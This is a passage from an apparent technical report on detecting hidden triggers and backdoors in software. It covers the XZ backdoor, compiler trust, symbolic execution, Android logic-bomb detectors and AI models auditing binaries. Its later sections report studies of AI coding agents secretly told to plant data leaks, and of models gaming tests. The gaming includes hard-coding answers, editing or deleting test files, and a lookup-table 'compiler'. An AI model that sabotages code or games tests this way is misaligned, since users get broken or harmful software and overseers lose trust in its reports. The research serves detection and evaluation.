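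Freund did not have the attacker's key and never triggered the payload. The delay came from preparatory code that ran when the server started, before anyone presented a key. This code also checked its environment, so the delay disappeared when Freund first started the server by hand, and he had to work out which features made it return. He then recorded the processor's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, and compared the recordings to find where they diverged.

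Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, when few distributions had included the affected versions outside their pre-release editions. The project published clean versions two months later. Lily would probably not have helped, since its fuzzer could not have triggered the backdoor. Freund succeeded because the backdoor's preparation measurably slowed every login, and he thought a half-second delay was worth investigating.

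### Comparing what builds produce

Malka proposes building a program once from its tarball and once from its repository, then comparing the compiled files. This avoids most of the harmless differences between the tarball and the repository. The build must be reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source twice under the same conditions gives files that are identical bit for bit. XZ's build is reproducible, so a distribution could compare its builds this way. Extra documentation in the tarball would not change the compiled library, but the backdoor would.

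Malka develops NixOS, a Linux distribution that had also shipped the bad version of XZ. The NixOS build needs XZ so early that the tools for building it from the repository do not yet exist. He suggests building XZ a second time, from the repository, once those tools are available.

For this check to work, the build also has to trigger the malicious instructions. Freund found that they changed the build only under certain conditions, including that it was producing a package for particular families of Linux distribution. If those conditions weren't met, the two builds might match even with the malicious instructions in the tarball.

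More commonly, several people build the same source independently and compare the results with the file that a distribution supplies. A match is strong evidence that the supplied file came from that source and that nobody altered it on the build server, but it doesn't show that the source is safe. If ten people had built the XZ tarball under the conditions its author wanted, all ten would have produced the same backdoored library. The PostgreSQL project addresses this problem by making the tarball reproducible, so that anyone can check that it came from the repository.

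Independent builders may also share a compromised compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. It also adds its own hidden instructions whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler, so the compiler's source code can be clean. Everyone who builds the login program with this compiler gets matching files with the same backdoor.

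Diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s, uses a second compiler to look for such hidden instructions. Let A be the suspect compiler and S its source code, and suppose that compiling S with A reproduces A exactly. The tester then does the following:

1. Compile S with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, should behave like A, although its bytes will differ because T generates different machine code.
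2. Compile S with B to produce C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, A and B are the same compiler in different machine code. They should translate S identically, so C should equal A. If A contains hidden instructions that are not in S, B and C will lack them and C will differ from A, provided T does not add the same instructions. T can have other bugs, as long as they do not affect this compilation.

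A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, S, but S could still contain a trigger in plain view, so somebody has to read it.

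## Examining code without running it: solvers, static detectors and reviewers

The secret reference number is visible in the fee calculator's code, but most programs are far longer, so readers need help deciding where to look. A solver can work out which inputs lead to a given line. A static detector, which analyses code without running it, can flag conditions that look suspicious. A person or an AI model then has to judge whether each condition belongs in the program.

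### From path condition to trigger value

Symbolic execution follows a program with unknowns in place of its inputs. In the fee calculator, let a be the amount in cents and r the reference number. After the first line, the fee is the formula ⌊2a/100⌋ instead of a number. The first decision checks whether the fee is below 50. That depends on a, so the tool follows both branches, recording a < 2,500 for one and a ≥ 2,500 for the other. The conditions recorded along one complete route make up its path condition.

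The tool passes each path condition to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying it or shows that there are none. The calculator's six possible paths are:

| Amount a | Reference number r | Fee returned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2,500 | Not 2718281828 | 50 |
| Below 2,500 | 2718281828 | 0 |
| 2,500 to 250,049 | Not 2718281828 | ⌊2a/100⌋ |
| 2,500 to 250,049 | 2718281828 | 0 |
| 250,050 or more | Not 2718281828 | 5,000 |
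| 250,050 or more | 2718281828 | 0 |

For the second row, the solver might return a = 0 and r = 2718281828. It gets the number directly from the equation, so a 64-bit secret would take hardly any longer to find.

If the tester runs one example from each path, three of the six runs return a fee of zero, but somebody still has to know that zero is wrong. If the tester also gives the solver the specification, the solver can search each path for an input whose fee differs from the specified one. On the three paths without the payload, it will show that no such input exists. Six searches therefore cover all 2⁶⁴ combinations of amount and reference number, which amounts to a proof for this small program.

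The tester must also choose which values to treat as unknown. Suppose that in the library's late-fee function only the due date is unknown, and the tool reads today's date from the clock. The tool then compares two known dates, today's and 17 May 2029. The comparison is false, so the tool never considers the other branch. If the tester also treats the clock as unknown, the solver returns the date immediately. To find Davis Lu's kill switch this way, the tester would have had to treat the directory's reply about his account as unknown.

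### MineSweeper on four pieces of malware

In the late 2000s, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, applied this method to real malware. Their tool, MineSweeper, needs no source code. It does run the malware, inside an emulator, because much malware unpacks its code only while running. An analyst uses it as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the kinds of input that might hold the trigger, such as the clock, the keyboard or the network. If the analyst has no idea, MineSweeper lists the inputs that the program reads.
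2. MineSweeper replaces those inputs with unknowns and executes everything else normally.
3. At each decision that depends on an unknown, it builds a path condition for both branches and asks a solver whether each is possible.
4. For each possible path, it runs the malware again with the solver's values, so that the analyst can watch what happens.

Mixing unknowns with ordinary execution kept the formulas small. At most one instruction in about 20,000 depended on an unknown.

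| Malware | Trigger | Decisions that depended on it | Total time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NetSky, an email worm | 26 February 2004, from 6 to 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 min |
| MyDoom, an email worm | Attacks on 1 and 3 February 2004, stops spreading on 12 February | 11 | 28 min |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records typing | A keyword in the title of the window in use | 2 | 2 min |
| TFN, a tool for flooding websites | Commands arriving over the network | 14 | 21 min |

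Someone who ran NetSky at a random moment in 2004 would have had about one chance in 2,900 of seeing the attack. MineSweeper found the day, month, year and hours of the attack by solving six comparisons.

These four programs had known triggers, so Brumley and colleagues could confirm that MineSweeper found them all. The experiment shows that the method works on malware of that period, but four samples are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The keylogger searched for its keyword with a standard library function that compares one letter at a time. Each letter created new branches, so MineSweeper made very slow progress until the researchers replaced the function with a short formula meaning "the title contains the keyword".

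### Too many paths, and conditions a solver cannot invert

The difficulty with the keylogger is an example of path explosion, the rapid growth in the number of paths through a program, which also makes full path coverage infeasible. A tool that explores the paths one by one may run out of time or memory before it reaches the trigger.

In *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested how three tools handled this and other difficulties. They wrote 62 tiny programs, each with a harmless "bomb" that a tool could trigger only by overcoming one particular difficulty. The tools had five minutes for each program.

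| What makes the condition difficult | Programs | Solved by Angr | Solved by KLEE | Solved by Triton |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The input takes an indirect route, such as through a file | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The input overruns its space in memory | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The input selects a position in memory | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The input selects which code runs next | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Arithmetic with fractions | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
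| Whole numbers too large for their type | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Calls to library functions | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A value that the tool does not treat as unknown | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The input selects something outside the program, such as a file | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several parts running at the same time | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptographic functions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 21 | 9 | 3 |

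Angr's score rose from 16 to 21 when the time limit increased from one minute to five, but did not improve further with 30 minutes. These results are for the tools as they were in 2017, and Xu and colleagues point out that some of the failures, such as those on oversized numbers, could be fixed with more engineering alone. The loops are harder in principle. One of the loop programs halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The bomb goes off if this takes exactly 25 steps. Trying the numbers from 1 to 100 would quickly find one that works (100 does), but all three tools failed.

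When a program hashes its input and compares the result with a stored hash, the path condition is easy to write down, but solving it means inverting a one-way function. In the example that Xu and colleagues print, only the first character of the input affects the hash, so trying all 256 possible characters would trigger the bomb almost instantly. A fuzzer and a solver can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses when the secret is short, but neither will find a long one.

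Brumley and colleagues suggest a partial workaround for such a condition, in which the tool skips the comparison and runs the code behind it. The analyst would see what the payload does without learning the trigger. This would expose a payload stored as ordinary code behind a hash check, but not an encrypted one like mathmain's.

### How TriggerScope picks out suspicious conditions

The solver treats the comparison in the fee calculator like any other and reports six paths without singling out the three that matter. This is a minor problem with six paths, but a phone app may have many thousands. TriggerScope, the Android tool by Fratantonio and colleagues, addresses this by looking for conditions that hold only in narrow circumstances, and puts less weight on what the code behind them does.

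TriggerScope first works out what each condition means. In compiled Android code, a comparison between today's date and a fixed date ends in a bare check of whether a stored value is zero. The tool uses symbolic execution to trace that value back and label it, for example as "the current time is after 22 December 2016".

The tool then works out which conditions control each block of code and simplifies them. Suppose a function runs only if q holds, then takes one branch if the date condition p holds and another if not. Code after the branches rejoin has the condition (p and q) or (not p and q), which simplifies to q. Without the simplification, the tool would wrongly treat that code as depending on the date.

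The remaining stages discard conditions that are unlikely to matter. Fratantonio and colleagues tested them on 9,582 Google Play apps that all used the time, the location or incoming text messages. The analysis finished within its one-hour limit for 9,313 apps. The table shows how many of those 9,313 apps each successive stage still flagged.

| What a condition must do to remain suspicious | Apps flagged | False positive rate |
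|---|---:|---:|
| Depend on the time, the location or a text message | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Also compare it with a fixed value or range | 462 | 4.96% |
| Also control a sensitive operation, such as using the network or a file | 117 | 1.26% |
| Also pass filters for harmless checks, such as whether a date has been set | 35 | 0.38% |

TriggerScope also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test. It was compared with three tools that were not designed to find logic bombs. One, which looked for suspicious combinations of permissions, missed eight of the malicious apps, and a machine-learning detector missed 11. The third, which follows private data through an app, flagged 69 per cent of the clean apps it analysed.

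The 35 flagged apps include two with real backdoors, which the researchers counted as false alarms because the apps came from the benign collection. One of the two was for locking a lost phone remotely. Anyone who knew a long string hard-coded in the app could unlock any phone running it by sending that string in a text message. Most of the other 33 apps had ordinary reasons for their conditions. For example, one displayed "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone's coordinates matched the station's.

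The perfect detection rate is limited evidence of how well TriggerScope works. An independent team wrote 11 of the 14 malicious apps for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, so only three came from real attacks. Even if the 14 were a random sample of logic bombs, the calculation behind the 3/n bound would allow a miss rate of up to 19 per cent. The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen apps that TriggerScope had not flagged as suspicious and found no missed triggers, but by the same calculation up to 14 per cent of such apps could contain one.

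TriggerScope would not flag either sabotaged calculator, even inside an Android app. The payment company's secret is a reference number, which is not one of the three kinds of input the tool tracks. The late-fee function does compare the date with a fixed value, but charging nothing is not a sensitive operation. Like ROSA's check on system calls, the third stage can only catch a payload that does something more noticeable than change a number.

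### An attempt to reproduce the result

TriggerScope's developers could not share the tool, so nobody outside the project could test it. Samhi and Bartel therefore built their own version, TSOpen, from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps (*On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, 2021). The analysis succeeded for about 80 per cent of them. TSOpen flagged 99,651 apps, and 98 per cent of the triggers it reported were time-related.

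To estimate how many of these were false alarms, Samhi and Bartel used VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. The false positive rate was 17 per cent even when one product's warning was enough to count an app as malicious, and it approached 25 per cent under stricter definitions. On a smaller collection of benign apps, chosen in the same way as TriggerScope's, TSOpen flagged 3,099 of the 7,297 it managed to analyse, whereas TriggerScope had flagged 35 of 9,313.

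The researchers then looked for a change that would bring the rate down to the published 0.38 per cent. Much depended on which operations counted as sensitive. Their list had 12,755 Android functions and included such everyday actions as displaying text or writing to a log. When they removed functions at random, they had to drop more than 11,500, about 90 per cent of the list, to reach 0.38 per cent. Dropping that many raised the share of malicious apps that TSOpen missed from 46 per cent to between 70 and 95 per cent. (Some of those apps may have contained no logic bomb, so the share of bombs missed could be lower.)

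Random removal is crude, and removing just the 68 most frequently used functions achieved the same false positive rate. Samhi and Bartel do not report how many malicious apps that shorter list would miss. Examining only code in the app's own package brought the rate to about 0.3 per cent. But in some apps more than 93 per cent of the code lies outside that package, and an attacker could put the bomb there.

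It remains unclear why the two tools differ so much. TriggerScope's developers had lost the list of benign apps and could not run their tool on the new ones. They read the paper on TSOpen and saw no significant problem with the tool. They also shared three of the 14 malicious apps, and TSOpen found the same bombs in all three. Samhi and Bartel suspect that TriggerScope ignored common libraries, a step its paper does not describe, but filtering out libraries only reduced TSOpen's count to 1,701 apps.

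TSOpen was more useful for finding malicious code within an app than for deciding whether an app was malicious. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, starting from the conditions TSOpen reported, and located malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

### Why a hidden condition does not show malice

The tools above use fixed rules to define a suspicious condition. *Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead flags unusual conditions, using a model trained on 10,000 conditions from ordinary apps. It traces data from 1,285 Android functions, which report information such as the phone's model, contacts and location, to find which conditions depend on that data. For each condition, it then measures nine features of the code it controls, including how many functions run only under that condition and how much the two branches differ.

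Difuzer flagged 339 of 10,000 malicious apps, or 259 when it ignored outside libraries. The researchers examined 102 of the 259 by hand and confirmed a logic bomb in 30. In nearly all of the other 72, the flagged condition controlled a suspicious operation but did not set off the malicious code. Their own version of TriggerScope detected only two of the 30 bombs, partly because many triggers depended on something other than time, location or text messages.

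The researchers who developed Difuzer ran it on 10,000 apps that they considered benign. It flagged 354, slightly more than among the malicious apps, so a flag from Difuzer is no evidence that an app is malicious. They did not design it to identify malicious apps, but checking the flagged apps did lead them to intrusive advertising apps, and Google removed eight of these from its store.

Honest and malicious programmers often write the same condition. One of the 102 apps checked whether it was running on an emulator, as evasive malware does, but only displayed a warning if it was. Samhi and Bartel found an app for cheating in exams that vibrated in a fixed pattern when a particular text message arrived, and remote-control malware contains the same kind of comparison. The condition doesn't show what the code behind it does or whether the user agreed to it, and a reviewer has to know both to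 tell legitimate code from malicious code.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose one program in 10,000 contains a logic bomb, and a store scans a million programs with a detector that finds every bomb and has a false positive rate of 0.38 per cent. The detector flags all 100 programs that contain bombs and about 3,800 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only 2.6 per cent of its alarms are genuine.

If a share b of programs contain bombs, and a detector flags a share d of those programs and a share f of clean ones, it raises f(1 − b)/(db) false alarms for every true one. If one program in 10,000 contains a bomb, TSOpen's false positive rate of 17 per cent means about 1,700 false alarms per true alarm, even if the detector finds every bomb. With a false positive rate of 0.38 per cent, a detector that misses 70 to 95 per cent of bombs raises between 127 and 760 false alarms per true alarm.

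Checking 38 false alarms for each bomb may still be manageable. If each alarm took two minutes, as in Samhi and Bartel's manual analysis, one person could check all 3,900 alarms from a million programs in about 130 hours and find 100 bombs. At a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent, the work would take that person nearly three years full time.

The ratio also depends on how likely a bomb was before the scan. If trains refuse to start after a visit to a rival's workshop, for example, an analyst might put the chance of a bomb at one in ten. An alarm from the same detector, with its 0.38 per cent false-positive rate, would then be right about 97 per cent of the time.

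### Asking AI models to examine compiled programs

An AI reviewer can in principle read the code behind a condition and assess whether it makes sense in that program, which the detectors cannot do. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with a benchmark called BinaryAudit, described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. Co-author Michał Kowalczyk belongs to Dragon Sector, the group that examined the Polish trains.

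The researchers added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to machines on a network. They compiled the programs and removed the source code and debugging information. An AI agent received a compiled program and tools such as Ghidra, which turn machine code into something more readable. The agent had to decide whether the program contained a backdoor and give the address of the function containing it. In a few tasks, it instead received three programs and had to identify which ones had been altered.

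The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of the backdoors. Gemini 3 Pro found 44 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37 per cent. In 28 per cent of trials on clean programs, the models reported backdoors or other problems that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed that an attacker could run commands through one server's cache setting, but the code only reads that setting as a number. Grabowski and colleagues had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and believe a skilled human could find them fairly easily, though they tested no human analysts.

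The lighttpd backdoor ran any command that arrived in an undocumented HTTP header. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. A search for suspicious text turned up nothing, so the model listed the system functions that each part of the server used. One library used a function that runs shell commands. The model traced the call to a function whose name contained "check_debug_header", read its code, and confirmed that the server used it. As with Davis Lu's kill switch, a revealing name helped the reviewer.

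Claude Opus 4.6 failed to detect an equally simple backdoor in dnsmasq. Seven added lines ran a shell command taken from a network packet whenever the packet contained a certain option. The model found the right function and the call that started the shell, but it did not check where the command came from. It attributed the call to dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts, moved on to other functions and never returned. A tool that tracks data through a program, as Difuzer does, might have shown that the command came from the network.

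In one BinaryAudit task, which involves a time bomb in lighttpd, the model had to compare several copies of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 solved this task every time, in seven minutes on average, according to *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, a results page from Quesma, the company that runs the benchmark. One task is not enough to show how well models find time bombs in general.

### What the later BinaryAudit results add

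The 28 per cent figure combines many models, and some did much better. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which covers 26 models, a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46 per cent of the backdoors with no false reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent but wrongly flagged 17 per cent of clean programs.

A model can also avoid false reports by rarely reporting anything. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4* shows that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, gave the right answer every time on seven of the tasks with clean programs, but at its standard setting it found only 2 per cent of the backdoors.

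Even a model with no false reports in this benchmark might raise too many false alarms in a software store. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made about a hundred runs over all 33 tasks. Even if all of those runs had used clean programs and produced no false reports, the 3/n bound would still allow a false positive rate of about 3 per cent. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001 per cent for practical use. If one program in 10,000 contained a bomb and the detector found every bomb, their target would allow at most one false alarm for every ten bombs found.

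As of late November 2026, Quesma's benchmark included no models released after spring 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so its results probably understate how well AI can now find planted code.

### AI review of source code

Source code should be easier to review than machine code because it keeps the names and comments the programmer wrote. Two papers from August 2026 examine AI review of malicious source code, but neither measures how often models find hidden triggers. A pilot study in *MalTotal* (2026) tested whether models understand what malicious code does, using 50 malicious projects in each of five programming languages. It included no clean projects, so it could not measure how often the models raise false alarms.

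*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) deals with pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In one case, an AI reviewer rejected a malicious change but failed to identify the flaw, which let users of one project reach another project's data. If the author fixes only what the reviewer complained about and resubmits the change, the flaw may get through. A benchmark that counts only correct rejections would record this case as a success. Most BinaryAudit tasks avoid this problem by requiring the location of the backdoor.

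The paper also points out that the flaw may not be visible in the changed lines. A reviewer may have to read unchanged code elsewhere in the repository to see what the change makes possible. An attacker can similarly split a trigger across two changes, adding a harmless-looking counter in the first and code that depends on its value in the second.

### Human reviewers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often human reviewers find a planted trigger. The closest is *Coding With "Enemy"* (Ye and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which developers worked with AI coding agents secretly instructed to sabotage the project. RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* summarises the results. The 107 participants spent five hours building an online shop, while the agents tried to add code that sent made-up personal data to an outside address.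 The malicious code ended up in the project in 83 of the 88 sessions without a monitor. Of the participants, 86 per cent reported a security-related background and 70 per cent had more than three years of coding experience, so inexperience does not explain this result.

In other sessions, a second AI model monitored the agent and displayed security warnings. *Coding with the Enemy* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of developers accepted the code even after the monitor had flagged the malicious step. A detector's accuracy therefore sets only an upper limit on its usefulness, because somebody has to act on its alarms. People who have seen dozens of false alarms for each true one may be even less inclined to act on them.

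The sabotage in this experiment was a data leak with no reported trigger, so the results may not carry over to logic bombs. A reviewer might notice an odd comparison with a date or a number more readily than one extra network call. But a leak that waits for a trigger sends nothing while the developer tries out the program. The shop also had to pass automatic checks at each of five stages, and code that copies customers' data elsewhere can pass them as long as the shop still works.

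## When passing tests is the reward for an AI system

Most coding models, unlike the agents in the online-shop experiment, get no secret instructions to sabotage a project. But their developers train them by rewarding programs that pass tests, so the tests help determine what kind of programs they learn to write.

### From test results to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for code. Developers take a bug that a public project has already fixed and restore the project to its state before the fix. The model edits the old code, guided by a description of the bug. A test harness then runs tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it. The model does not see these tests, but it is rewarded when its code passes them.

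Suppose there are n tests, each with an input xᵢ and an environment eᵢ. Let O(xᵢ, eᵢ, p(xᵢ, eᵢ)) be 1 if the oracle accepts what program p does on that pair, and 0 if it does not. The reward is the pass rate:

R(p) = (1/n) × Σ O(xᵢ, eᵢ, p(xᵢ, eᵢ)), summed over i = 1 to n.

Many developers use a stricter version that gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. In both versions, R depends only on what the program does on those n pairs. If p and q behave identically on all of them, R(p) = R(q), even if they behave differently on other inputs. The sabotaged fee calculator and a clean one both get the full reward on the ten earlier tests.

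Suppose a model writes eight fee calculators in one round of training. Four are correct, one contains the bomb, and three get the minimum fee wrong. With all-or-nothing rewards, five programs get 1 and three get 0, so the average is 0.625. A common training method compares each program's reward with this average. The five passing programs, including the one with the bomb, are each 0.375 above it, so training makes programs like them more likely and programs like the three failing ones less likely.

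Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a fuller record of the training would not help, even if it included every answer, every reward and all the model's internal quantities. If the grader's decisions are the only information about correctness, this record looks statistically the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. No correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The remedy is outside information, such as an audit by someone who knows what the fee should be.

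### Why indifference does not create triggers

Rewarding a model for passing tests does not necessarily produce logic bombs. Training can reinforce only programs that the model sometimes writes, and a model with no tendency to compare reference numbers with 2718281828 will practically never do so by chance. A calculator without that check would also receive the same reward.

Ordinary mistakes are different, because models already make them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes training on test results as a filter that changes how often a model's answers pass, but not the mix of passing answers. Suppose 38 per cent of a model's programs are correct, 2 per cent are wrong but pass, and 60 per cent fail. If training raises the pass rate to 100 per cent without changing that mix, 95 per cent will be correct and 5 per cent will be wrong but pass. Training will have made undetected errors two and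 a half times as common while raising the average reward from 0.4 to 1.

The mix of correct and incorrect programs that pass the tests can change during training, because making a neural network more likely to write one program also changes its chances of writing others. Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which errors become a larger share of the accepted answers. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, until they added audits.

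*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model learns to exploit weak tests as it is trained to write code. Zhang trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 simple Python tasks, rewarding one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with a separate set of about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the version trained on the larger set was only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, about 48 per cent were definitely wrong. But such programs were as common at the start of training as later, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. The training seems to have selected errors the model already made, without teaching it to exploit the tests. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

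### When special-casing pays

The reward is not indifferent between a program that passes and an honest attempt that fails. Suppose the task is to count the ways of paying an amount with coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, and the model can see the four tests. It could write this:

```
def ways_to_pay(cents):
    answers = {10: 4, 25: 13, 50: 49, 100: 242}
    return answers.get(cents, 0)
```

All four answers are right, but the function is wrong for every other positive amount. For 75 cents, it returns 0 instead of 121. If the model's honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, they earn 0.3 on average, while this table earns 1. Training will then favour the table whenever the model happens to try it. If honest attempts passed 99 per cent of the time, the table would earn only 0.01 more. The incentive to use such a table is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually fails.

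In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 difficult programming problems. They deliberately used a test harness with weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. The models had learned about these weaknesses from their instructions or from documents. A stricter checker without those weaknesses ran the same inputs, but its results did not affect the reward.

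In all four models, the rewarded pass rate rose well above the strict one. Instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The strict checker also wrongly accepted hard-coded answers because it used the same test inputs. In one setting, these answers made up most of the passes it recorded for the two Qwen models.

Hu's models learned to cheat and Zhang's apparently did not, probably because their tests had different kinds of weakness. Zhang's tests missed a different error in each task, so passing one by luck did not help a model pass the next. In Hu's tests, a model could exploit each weakness on every task. Learning to cheat may also have wider effects. Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to cheat became misaligned more broadly.

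### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected answer to contradict the description. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking these instructions.

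GPT-5, released in August 2025, passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. The other seven models were also from 2025. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files.

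If one test requires f(2) to be 4 and another requires it to be 5, a function can pass both by counting its calls and changing its answer. Some models wrote functions like this. Such a function has an accumulated-state trigger, although it was written to pass tests and not to harm anyone.

These rates measure what models do when no honest solution exists, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary work. Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, letting the model hand the problem to a human cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent.

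### EvilGenie: cheating on solvable problems

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object that editing an incorrect test may be what a user would want. They used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all of which can be solved honestly. Agents could read and edit the test files, but the researchers kept back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. The table gives results for three models from 2025 on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests.

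| Outcome | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Shortcut that solves only some cases | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed or deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |

Most of the cases in the last row are probably harmless, because Gemini usually deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers, and some of the tests were almost impossible to pass honestly. The agents hard-coded answers on four, three and two of these problems respectively.

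Across all the problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were cheating, three were shortcuts and four were honest mistakes. Three of Claude's shortcuts also passed the hidden tests. GPT-5, which judged submissions by reading the code, wrongly flagged one submission on the unambiguous problems and missed no known case. However, only 12 of the 308 submissions used to compare judges were real cases, and people read few of the submissions that no method had flagged.

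Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in one shared setup. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. But the problems didn't get harder as the models improved, so the more capable models may still cheat on harder tasks.

### SpecBench: the gap in larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 larger tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combine features in ways the specification requires. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, from December 2025, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026.

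Nearly every agent scored close to 100 per cent on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

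The clearest case of special-casing was a C compiler. Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it kept the candidate with the highest score on the visible tests.

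Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. SpecBench counts the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, but much of it looks like ordinary unfinished work. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could check their work against the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration, while the library the user had requested was unused or missing.

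### TestJack: auditing programs that have already passed

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, published in October 2026, re-examined 4,487 submissions that had passed five coding benchmarks. They came from Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each submission, an AI auditor did the following:

1. It listed the requirements in the task description and noted which ones the benchmark's tests left unchecked.
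2. It examined the code for defects and suspicious patterns, and wrote new tests for any problem it suspected.
3. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed and the submission failed.
4. A second AI agent rejected any test that demanded something the description did not require.

This is differential testing in which the task description determines which differences count. The audit found violations in 1,545 submissions (34.4 per cent), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent. The share with violations ranged from 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6 per cent on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 submissions.

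One task required a function to count the notes it could not move because of a conflict. The benchmark's test contained one conflict, and GPT-5.6 wrote code that always reported one. A test with two conflicts exposed the error. Yao and colleagues do not accuse the model of cheating, since the task's wording was partly to blame. The code for another task is harder to excuse. It had to make a compressed file smaller than another one, and it cut off the end of the data when the file was too large. The test compared only the sizes, so it accepted a file that nobody could decompress.

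The auditor also looked for code that checks for the test harness, which would be environment detection like Volkswagen's, but Yao and colleagues do not report how often it found any. The 34.4 per cent includes programs that only omit a required feature, so it is not a rate of cheating or of hidden triggers. None of these four benchmarks tested the strongest models available in December 2026.

### Hidden tests and changed inputs

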